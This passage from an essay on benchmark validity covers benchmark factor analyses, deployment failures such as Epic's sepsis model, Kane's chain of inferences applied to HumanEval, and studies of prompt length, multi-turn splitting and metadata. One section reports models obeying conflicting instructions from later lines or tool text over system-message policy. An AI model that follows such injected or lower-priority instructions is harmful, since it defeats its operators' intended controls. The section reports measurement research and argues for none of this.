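In the usual analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation and tracked model size fairly closely. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor largely reflected size, which would also cast doubt on the general factor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found. But the evidence is mixed, because the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns transformed the scores without including size. The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, may therefore explain most of the change.

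Kearns then hid one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task. The much larger error from size alone suggests that benchmark scores contain useful information beyond model size. However, these results do not show whether the scores predict performance in deployment, and Kearns acknowledges that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are contrived.

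### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

Critics can also point to machine-learning systems that predate current language models and that tested well but disappointed in use. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2020) collected published accounts of deployments and found problems at every stage. After deploying 150 models, the travel site Booking.com reported that better model performance often brought no business gain, partly because the company measured clicks, which did not reliably turn into bookings.

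In another case, engineers used an emulator on the ground to prepare software that would control a radio on the International Space Station. Conditions in orbit were so harsh that the software couldn't handle them, and the engineers could run only some of the planned experiments. Unlike Booking.com, which measured the wrong outcome, the radio team used a test environment that left out important conditions. Paleyes and colleagues did not aim to count successes and failures, so their survey can't show how often deployments go wrong.

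Models that do equally well on a test may behave differently when conditions change, even if the test data closely match the training data and the task is the right one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same training process can produce many such models, and calls that process underspecified. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which model the developers get.

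They explain the idea with a simple epidemic model. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 equally well. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. A forecaster can't determine which peak to expect from the early data, however accurately a model fits them.

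The same thing happened with real systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the standard score was a poor predictor of which copies would do better. They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

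Underspecification is different from learning a misleading shortcut that the test rewards. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks improved its test results, so every well-trained copy would have tended to use them. With underspecification, some copies may be good, but the test can't identify which ones.

Underspecification may help explain why models that tied on the tissue slides performed so differently at a new hospital, although they also differed in design and training. It gives more reason to distrust ties on a benchmark than to distrust large leads.

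### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospitals which patients were at risk. It developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on adults admitted to their own hospital system in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. (MedCity News (2021) mistook the figure for the share of patients the model classified correctly.)

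The model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of patients, though sepsis occurred in only 7% of hospitalizations. Even if it had caught every case, more than half of its alerts would have been false.

Part of the explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A model can accurately predict which patients will be billed for sepsis and still be a poor early warning for doctors.

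Results also varied greatly between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for this first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes Epic's second version, released in 2022, which learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Although the second version still produced many false alerts, it achieved AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This fits the idea that the old definition and the lack of local training caused the first version's poor results, but Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, so it is hard to know how much each change helped.

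*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 eye photographs from Thailand's national screening program for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. All the photographs were clear enough to diagnose. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed such a system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

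A researcher can exclude a photograph that is too dark or blurred, but a nurse has to take another or send the patient to a specialist. An algorithm could therefore be excellent at reading clear photographs and still create a lot of extra work that a test on gradable photographs can't reveal.

*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter about the Thai study, concluded that the technology wasn't working well in production yet. But in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 Thai patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening disease in live use. It still referred 31.5% of patients to specialists, for reasons including ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as disease. So the earlier results may have been right about the algorithm's diagnostic skill, but they covered only part of what the clinics needed.

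### How far the critique reaches

The last step in the critics' argument is the weakest, because a score can be a poor measure of a quality and still predict a useful outcome. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this themselves, since they treat predictive validity as a question of how useful a measurement is, separate from what it means. For instance, income is a crude measure of social and economic status, but it would still help predict what people buy.

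Raji and colleagues may also be right that ImageNet's categories are arbitrary, but the ranking of model designs held when Salaudeen and Hardt replaced those categories. That result doesn't support claims that a high score shows general visual understanding.

Critics can reasonably reply that someone still has to show that benchmark scores predict results in deployment. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks in the 445-article review came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, which is still not a deployment. Some critics would also require a separate justification for each use of a score. Without outcome data, a company cannot know whether its benchmark is a crude but useful predictor, like income, or a poor one, like Booking.com's clicks.

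Another fair objection is that old clinical systems are weak evidence about general-purpose language models. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression with fixed coefficients that did one job, whereas a language model has much broader training and can take instructions about a new setting. The failure rate of one is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate of the other. But some causes of failure depend less on the technology. A better model doesn't help much if the company has chosen the wrong outcome, or if its test leaves out the difficult inputs.

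Underspecification is harder to judge. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a stronger image classifier trained on far more data, and its copies still varied more on distorted images than on the standard test. But the largest language model they studied had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

More recent evidence shows how much one model's attempts at the same task can vary. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition, in which each entrant wrote one script to estimate the effects of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. They generated 20 scripts. Three failed to run, and eight did about as well as the middling human entries. Five made extreme errors, mostly because of subtle conceptual mistakes, and two of those five were off by more than 100 billion standard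 deviations. An average pass rate would not distinguish a small error from an enormous one.

An analyst would notice the worst of these errors immediately, and newer models now outperform the one tested. The study is also a benchmark with simulated outcomes, so it doesn't measure performance in a deployment. It still gives companies a good reason to run the same task several times and check how large the errors are.

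Finally, some of the critics' targets are out of date. GLUE no longer challenges leading models, the review covers articles only up to 2024, and the leaderboard that Kearns used closed in March 2025 because its tests had become obsolete. Some newer benchmarks use samples of professional work, which partly addresses the complaint about artificial tasks. But realistic items are not enough if the selection is skewed. The 25,326 Thai photographs came from patients in a real screening program, but the dataset excluded photographs that were too poor to grade.

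## The case that each use of a score needs its own justification

People who hold a third position think that validity is a property of a particular inference from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. Defenders and critics both tend to ask whether a benchmark is good, but people in this third group think nobody can answer that until someone states what they want to conclude from the score. For example, a HumanEval result may be good evidence that one model writes short Python functions better than another, but almost no evidence of how well either model processes invoices.

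### Origins in psychological and educational testing

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating under the same conditions. But a psychologist who concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to rule out rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

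Samuel Messick later treated validity as a judgment about both what a score means and how people use it, including the consequences. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) proposes checking such judgments by writing down every step from the score to the conclusion or decision, listing what each step assumes, and looking for evidence on those assumptions. The main American testing standards also tie validity to a proposed use of the scores, as Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity*.

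### The chain from a score to a decision

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts Kane's method to machine learning. It writes an inference from a benchmark as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion, and A is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. More ambitious conclusions take more steps, and each step adds assumptions.

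| Step | Conclusion | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new items of the same kind | The model is independent of the test items, which are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and data, and are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well on the task itself | The test problem describes the task, the data cover its varieties, and the metric reflects success |
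| Decision | Someone should act on the result | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful side effects |

Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to stop anyone crossing, even if the others are sound.

The paper applies this to the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet is roughly its error rate at classifying images in general. Generalization is fairly well supported, although years of reuse made the models less independent of the test images. Extrapolation fails, because every model lost accuracy when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test, and small corruptions of the images also sharply reduce accuracy.

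Conceptualization has problems too. About 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but the dataset records only one. To compensate, the ImageNet competition counted a prediction as correct if any of the model's five guesses matched the recorded label. Given a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting on a street, a model could get full marks by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but would get nothing for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign.

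A claim about rankings needs less justification than a claim about error rates. New photographs can be harder and the metric can be crude, as long as neither changes which model scores higher. Models kept their order in the studies that Hardt relies on, and 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. Rankings were also largely consistent across metrics, although the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several labels per image. The paper therefore keeps the claim about rankings and drops the one about error rates.

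Rankings are not always the safer claim, though. The paper's other case is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 submitted models predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds using data from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. The results therefore showed that all the models predicted poorly, but did not reliably establish which was best at predicting grades, even on this test.

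### From a HumanEval score to billing code

The same steps apply to the sentence "this model passes 95% of HumanEval, so it can write our billing code."

Generalization is already a little uncertain. A model that scores 95% has solved about 156 of the 164 problems, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 91% to 97%. The problems have also been public since 2021, so the model may have trained on solutions to them.

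Extrapolating a benchmark result to other tasks makes the score less reliable, though not necessarily the ranking of models. All of Arimbur's models scored lower on the first attempt on MBPP, even though it too is a set of short Python functions.

The chain of inferences fails at conceptualization. HumanEval has no problems that involve patching an existing system, as the billing task does, and its unit tests can't show whether a reviewer would merge the patch. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that more of the same items wouldn't help, because a high score fits the descriptions "can program", "can write short, self-contained functions" and "recognizes familiar exercises" equally well. All three predict the same results on every item in the test but different results on the billing system.

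The decision also depends on how many bad patches the reviewers catch and how much harm the others do, so even a sound estimate of performance on billing tasks wouldn't be enough to make it.

A current model may well do this work easily, but the score isn't a good reason to think so. The company could justify using the score by showing, over several models, that HumanEval scores predict merged patches. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* asks for the same kind of evidence from anyone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning scores. Or the company could try the model on its own tickets, and then it wouldn't need the benchmark for this decision.

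Suppose the company has good evidence for every step, but from different studies. Reynolds warns that this may still not be enough:

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Two inferences may each have good enough evidence for their intended uses, but that may not justify combining them, with the conclusion of the first as the starting point of the second. For example, one study might test a bare model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, and another might test memos that a search-assisted product drafted and lawyers then reviewed. Both concern "legal work", but the first result isn't a premise of the second. Reynolds would have evaluators check whether adjoining studies match in the object tested, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period.

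Reynolds also gives the real example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from a claim and work back to the evidence it needs. They separate claims about a criterion, which is directly measurable, from claims about a construct such as reasoning. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

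GPQA directly measures whether a model can answer questions like the ones it contains. To support a claim about that ability alone, an evaluator mostly has to check that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds in the setting the claim is about. A claim about scientific questions in general also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on them, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams, which the benchmark's developers did not provide. For a claim about general reasoning, the evaluator must also show that the score reflects reasoning rather than memorized facts.

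In this framework, Salaudeen and colleagues judge benchmarks less harshly than the critics do. They argue that a flawed test of reasoning can still support a narrower claim, and, like Jacobs and Wallach, they allow that some scores may be useful only as predictors. They also warn that even when a property is measured perfectly, a claim can be invalid if the cut-off doesn't suit the context.

### Ranking agents by predictive validity

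Kane's method helps people reason about existing scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing leaderboards themselves so that they rank agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between rank in the test and rank outside it. The paper studies AI agents for industrial maintenance, which diagnose faults in equipment such as chillers and pumps. "Outside" covers three increasingly hard checks: unused scenarios from the same benchmark, a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, and reworded requests with renamed equipment or irrelevant details.

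A correlation describes a whole list of agents, so the proposal also needs a score for each agent c:

$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta \sigma_c - \gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

Here Ȳ is the agent's average on the benchmark, σ is how much its rank varies across the three checks, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual scenarios. An agent with a slightly lower average but steadier results could therefore rank above an erratic one. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ or run the study to test the idea. They have committed to publishing their position as refuted if it fails conditions fixed in advance. It would fail, for example, if the rank correlation were 0.85 or more on two of the three checks, because ordinary rankings would then already transfer well.

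Proponents' most direct evidence comes from a competition described by Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. All teams used the same language model and competed on the code and prompts around it, first on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution track. The ranking held up better in planning even though average scores fell further there, by 11.3 points compared with 1.4 in execution.

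The execution result is weak evidence that rankings fail to transfer. Each scenario is worth about 9 points, so the public leader's fall from 72.7% to 45.5% is a difference of only three scenarios, and teams of equal skill could easily swap places by chance. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.64 to 0.45, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive.

A bigger limitation is that all three checks use the benchmark's own scenarios and scoring. Patel and colleagues have no data yet on outcomes such as false alarms or how often operators overrule an agent. Establishing predictive validity in the usual sense would require data on an outcome of that kind, such as merged patches for the billing company. An agent could keep its rank on all three checks and still do poorly on such an outcome.

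### Cost and comparability

One objection is that a company that took all this literally might never finish evaluating a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* concedes that its framework demands a lot of researchers. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* reports some concern that even in educational testing, where these ideas began, the emphasis on interpretation and use has not moved from theory into practice. Also, if three vendors each justify their model with a different argument about different tasks, a buyer can't compare the results directly, as they can with three HumanEval scores.

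Justifying each use of a score doesn't require testing every use, which Cronbach and Meehl accepted no developer can do. They pointed out that evidence for some uses can support others. If a test gave scores for interest in 31 occupations, and 30 of them predicted people's careers as the test's theory said they should, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the 31st. Salaudeen and colleagues, who call a tailored evaluation for every claim intractable, would set the standard of evidence by the possible harm, so medical triage would need independent replication but a puzzle game would not. It also makes sense to work on the weakest step first. For the billing company that is conceptualization, so another benchmark of short functions would waste money.

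Software can speed up some of the checking. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that takes a plain description of a use and finds matching items from more than 20 benchmark suites in about five seconds. When the researchers changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of available items dropped sharply. A team that works in Go could quickly learn that a general coding score may be of little use to them.

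Comparability is harder to preserve. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities, risks, and impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common template in which every evaluation measures the amount of some concept in a population of instances, such as the share of acceptable patches among a quarter's billing tickets. A buyer could then see how two vendors' evaluations differ, but percentages from different sets of tickets would still not be comparable. The buyer would do better to run every shortlisted model on the same sample of the buyer's own tickets.

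### Where the three positions part

Everyone in this debate accepts that a 95% score on HumanEval doesn't mean a model will get 95% of billing tickets right. The important disagreements are about five narrower questions, and evidence can help answer all of them.

- Does the form of the instructions change what a model does? Rankings from bare prompts should hold if task IDs, retry counts and other metadata have little effect, or affect all models alike. Critics suspect that benchmarks leave out something important here.
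- Do thresholds carry over? Hardt's defense covers rankings and gives no particular reason to trust a cut-off. On the third view, a threshold needs evidence from the deployment that will use it, even if it has held on several benchmarks.
- Does a model behave the same way outside the test setting, for example in a chat product instead of through an API? If not, a score may fail to transfer even when the questions are identical.
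- Do coding scores predict performance in real codebases? A strong correlation would vindicate the benchmarks as predictors, whatever their faults as measures of programming ability.
- Do users get better results from models with higher scores? Defenders would expect large leads to show up in users' work. Critics would expect the wrong choice of outcome measure, or the way people use the model, to wipe out much of the gain.

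## Whether the form of production instructions changes model behaviour

Two instructions can describe the same task but differ in length, layout, role labels and surrounding detail. If these differences lower every model's score by the same amount, the ranking of the models doesn't change. When choosing between models, the average effect therefore matters less than how much the effect varies from model to model.

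### What production instructions look like

Companies rarely publish their full system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user message. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) instead merged four community collections of leaked, reconstructed and officially published prompts, which gave them 407 prompts from 62 vendors.

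| Type of product | Prompts | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 |

In every type except search assistants, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so these averages are a poor guide to any one product. A simple classifier labelled about 58% of the words as covering tools and protocols, such as how to call a search function or edit a file, and about 5% as covering safety policy. HumanEval and MBPP prompts contain no tool instructions.

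These figures are rough. People extracted or reconstructed most of the files, and outsiders can't confirm that the files are complete. Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 passages and found that the classifier had labelled 35 correctly (73%), including four of the six it had assigned to tools.

Five Claude models had both a leaked prompt and one published by Anthropic. The leaked versions averaged 20,215 words and the published ones 3,080, a mean ratio of 6.6, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Four of the leaked files contained most of the published wording, but the file for Sonnet 4.6 contained only 38% of it. Because all five pairs come from one company, they also can't establish the ratio for other vendors.

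Prompts inside ordinary software are simpler. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected about 57,500 prompts from Python code on GitHub and used a language model to label their parts. The average prompt had 6.85 blocks of instructions and 2.28 constraints, though nearly 14% had five constraints or more. Only 18% of the blocks stated the central task, while the rest covered things like style, format and input. About 89% of the prompts supplied some context, such as a document. Among prompts written for a standard chat interface, 64% had two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message.

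In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) studied 2,163 prompt templates, which are fixed texts with slots that software fills in. Slots for short details, such as a username or language, appeared in 43.4% of the templates, and slots for background, such as chat history, appeared in 19.5%.

Neither study of GitHub code covers companies' private software. The invented billing instruction looks fairly typical by their measures because it has a role, some context and a few constraints. But their categories are too broad to show how many real prompts contain task IDs or retry counts.

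### Structure and length

The best-known results on formatting are old. Sclar and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that small layout changes could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. That was an extreme case. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points across 53 tasks.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on the same questions in five kinds of wrapper, with prompts padded to a common length, and collected 140,000 answers. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and the differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could parse the answer. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hua and colleagues, who traced much of the reported sensitivity to crude rules for extracting answers.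 When a language model judged the answers instead, the rankings agreed across formats.

When a benchmark's grader can't parse a correct answer, the result is a measurement error that a better grader can fix. The same answer may be a real failure in a billing pipeline, because the next program needs a patch and can't use one embedded in an explanation. Improving the grader could therefore make the benchmark's ranking more stable while removing a difference between models that matters in production.

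Instruction length has been a bigger problem than layout in tests of current models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as an exact first word or a list of forbidden words. Software checked the essays against every rule, and the table gives the percentage that obeyed all of them.

| Rules in the prompt | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
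|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

If Sonnet 5 broke each rule independently, its result with 10 rules would imply a success rate p of about 99.4% per rule, since

$$p^{10} = 0.938$$

With 80 rules, it would then write a perfect essay about 60% of the time, but it wrote none in 160 attempts. The rules must have interfered with each other or become individually harder to follow. One likely reason is that most of the added rules required or banned particular words, and a short essay has limited room for required words. Rules about when to call a tool might not interfere with each other in this way, so a company should not adopt the drop between 20 and 40 rules as a cut-off.

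Most real prompts probably fall towards the left of this table. The GitHub prompts average 2.28 constraints. The 407 system prompts average about 12 lines with emphatic wording such as NEVER or IMPORTANT (4,725 in total), although a long prompt may have many more rules without such wording. A benchmark with one instruction represents the simplest of these prompts fairly well, but not the longest ones.

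Layout usually made little difference in Eliav's essays. With 40 or 80 rules, four of the models followed rules written as prose or a table at rates within 2.5 points of their rates for plain text. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose rate with 40 rules was 18.1 points lower for prose than for plain text. Its visible reply to the prose version often contained a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

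Layout mattered more in very long documents. Eliav had the models look up facts about a fictional universe, and they answered almost perfectly from every format up to about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%. It did worst, at 67%, with prose and with markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), partly because it declined to answer more often. Each figure is based on only 20 questions asked three times, but Haiku's gap of more than 40 points is too large to dismiss. No format was best for every model, so a company can't correct a benchmark result by applying one standard penalty for a long or messy prompt.

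### Cross-references

The billing instruction relies on a schema from an earlier task. The software has to fetch that schema and the model has to use it correctly, but HumanEval doesn't test either step. A tool that shortens prompts can also delete the reference to the schema.

The closest controlled experiments take a complete instruction and spread it over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this for six kinds of task, including programming problems from HumanEval. A simulated user began with the general request and revealed one further detail at a time. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full answer too early, and build on the wrong attempt even after the user supplied the right information.

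Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when it received the whole instruction at once, but lost 16.4 points, more than Luna. So ranking models on complete instructions doesn't show which will lose the least in conversation.

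Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. They replayed the conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model chose function calls and fell by 13.3 points on the HumanEval-derived coding tasks. A plausible explanation is that wrong early function calls misled the models, whereas early drafts of code contained work they could build on. Deleting old outputs to keep prompts short could therefore improve results in one pipeline and worsen them in another.

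Rewording the instruction might cause some of the loss by itself. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this with questions that require a model to combine several facts from retrieved documents. They compared answers to the original question, to all the reworded fragments in one message, and to the fragments spread over a conversation. Rewording the question and spreading out the fragments each lowered answer quality, and for some retrieval systems rewording caused much of the decline.

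Their study covered 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the software searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. The models were the same in both cases, so the extra loss came from how the software searched. Repeating the earlier details almost removed the loss for some retrieval systems.

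In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups that depended on the conversation so far. Other models lost between 2 and 16 points. Dependence on earlier turns may not explain the whole drop, because the language model that graded the answers didn't have the tool results from earlier requests.

These losses may also shrink. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had enough information, and concluded that training can largely close the gap caused by incomplete instructions. A company should therefore measure the loss on the model it plans to use rather than apply the 2025 figure.

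None of these experiments reproduces the billing case, where a single message refers to another task's output by its ID. In the experiments, the simulated users eventually supplied every detail in the conversation. No published controlled test seems to cover references like "the output of BILL-2291-a", although pipelines that pass work between agents depend on them.

### Roles and conflicting instructions

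Chat interfaces label each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers generally expect the system message to take priority. The billing company's system prompt might forbid renaming public functions, while a comment in the error log recommends renaming one. HumanEval gives the model one short request from one source, so a high score provides no evidence of which instruction the model would follow.

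Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied such conflicts by separating three things that usually change together: where an instruction appears, which role carries it, and what label describes it. In one scenario, up to five sources each give a different instruction for capitalizing field names. The wording stays fixed while the position, role or label changes, and software checks which instruction the reply followed. The study collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open models in the Qwen and gpt-oss families.

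When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the first in 23% to 63%. A developer who merges two messages into one could therefore change which instruction the model follows.

The Qwen models obeyed a policy in the system message less than half the time when a later line contradicted it. The gpt-oss models usually obeyed it when they acted at all. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, every model obeyed a policy less often, by 6 to 49 points, when it came in the system message (or gpt-oss's equivalent) than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. A keyword search found that fewer than 3% of the replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict, so a developer might not notice the problem from the output.

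Models also differed widely in other tests. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that 32 model configurations upheld the system's instruction in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with a user. Overall scores, which also covered conflicts with text returned by tools, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Among the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system, some the user, and some treated the two alike.

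The role an instruction is given in can matter even when no instructions conflict. Eliav moved the same 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message and left the system prompt empty. Haiku's compliance rose 6.6 points, Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell 8.7 points, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. The difference between Haiku and Gemini shifted by 15 points, which is more than many of the differences buyers rely on to choose a model. This is better evidence against applying a benchmark ranking to production than a large drop shared by every model would be.

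### Metadata

No published experiment seems to test whether a task ID or a retry count changes a model's work. Evidence on other small details suggests that either could be harmful.

Dates are the best-studied example. Many open models come with a chat template, code that arranges messages before the model processes them, and the template often inserts the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), changing this date within a plausible range made models switch between right and wrong answers on some test items. Two runs of the same benchmark a week apart may therefore use different prompts, and evaluators rarely record the date.

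Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score, but not for a user who sends a single request. In a preliminary test on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, *Dating the Model* (2026) changed the user's location instead of the date, and performance on a multiple-choice knowledge test shifted by about as much.

*MemToC* (2026) comes closest to testing retry counts. It studies what models do when a tool's answer conflicts with what they learned in training. The standard prompt included a sentence telling the model that it could not call the tool again. Like "Attempt 3 of 4", this sentence describes a limit on the process and gives no information about the right answer. When researchers removed it, Llama 3.1 8B followed correct tool answers 9.3 points less often, but its ability to resist wrong ones did not clearly change. The result covers one sentence and one small model from 2024,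 so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

Metadata that ought to help can also make models perform worse. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 19.2 points on one test and 3.2 on another when models were told to weigh retrieved claims by their confidence labels. The models interpreted the labels correctly but then preferred high-confidence claims that applied to the wrong period. Similarly, a model shown a retry count could abandon a sound approach because two attempts had failed for an unrelated reason.

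### Real sessions and split tasks at JetBrains

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, combined data on real use with a controlled test. The researchers, who work at the programming software company JetBrains, analysed 4,782 sessions in which developers used a coding agent. Of these sessions, 50.9% had a single user message and 33% had three or more.

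The longer sessions looked different from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents make changes to real software projects. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but only about 45% of the developers' messages. In the other messages, developers asked the agent to do things like explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, and they often switched between these within a session. Three public collections of coding sessions each had a different mix, so a benchmark that closely matched JetBrains' users could still be unrealistic for another company's users.

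For the controlled test, a language model rewrote each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as three successive requests. The requirements, the software project and the final tests stayed the same. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, attempted each version three times.

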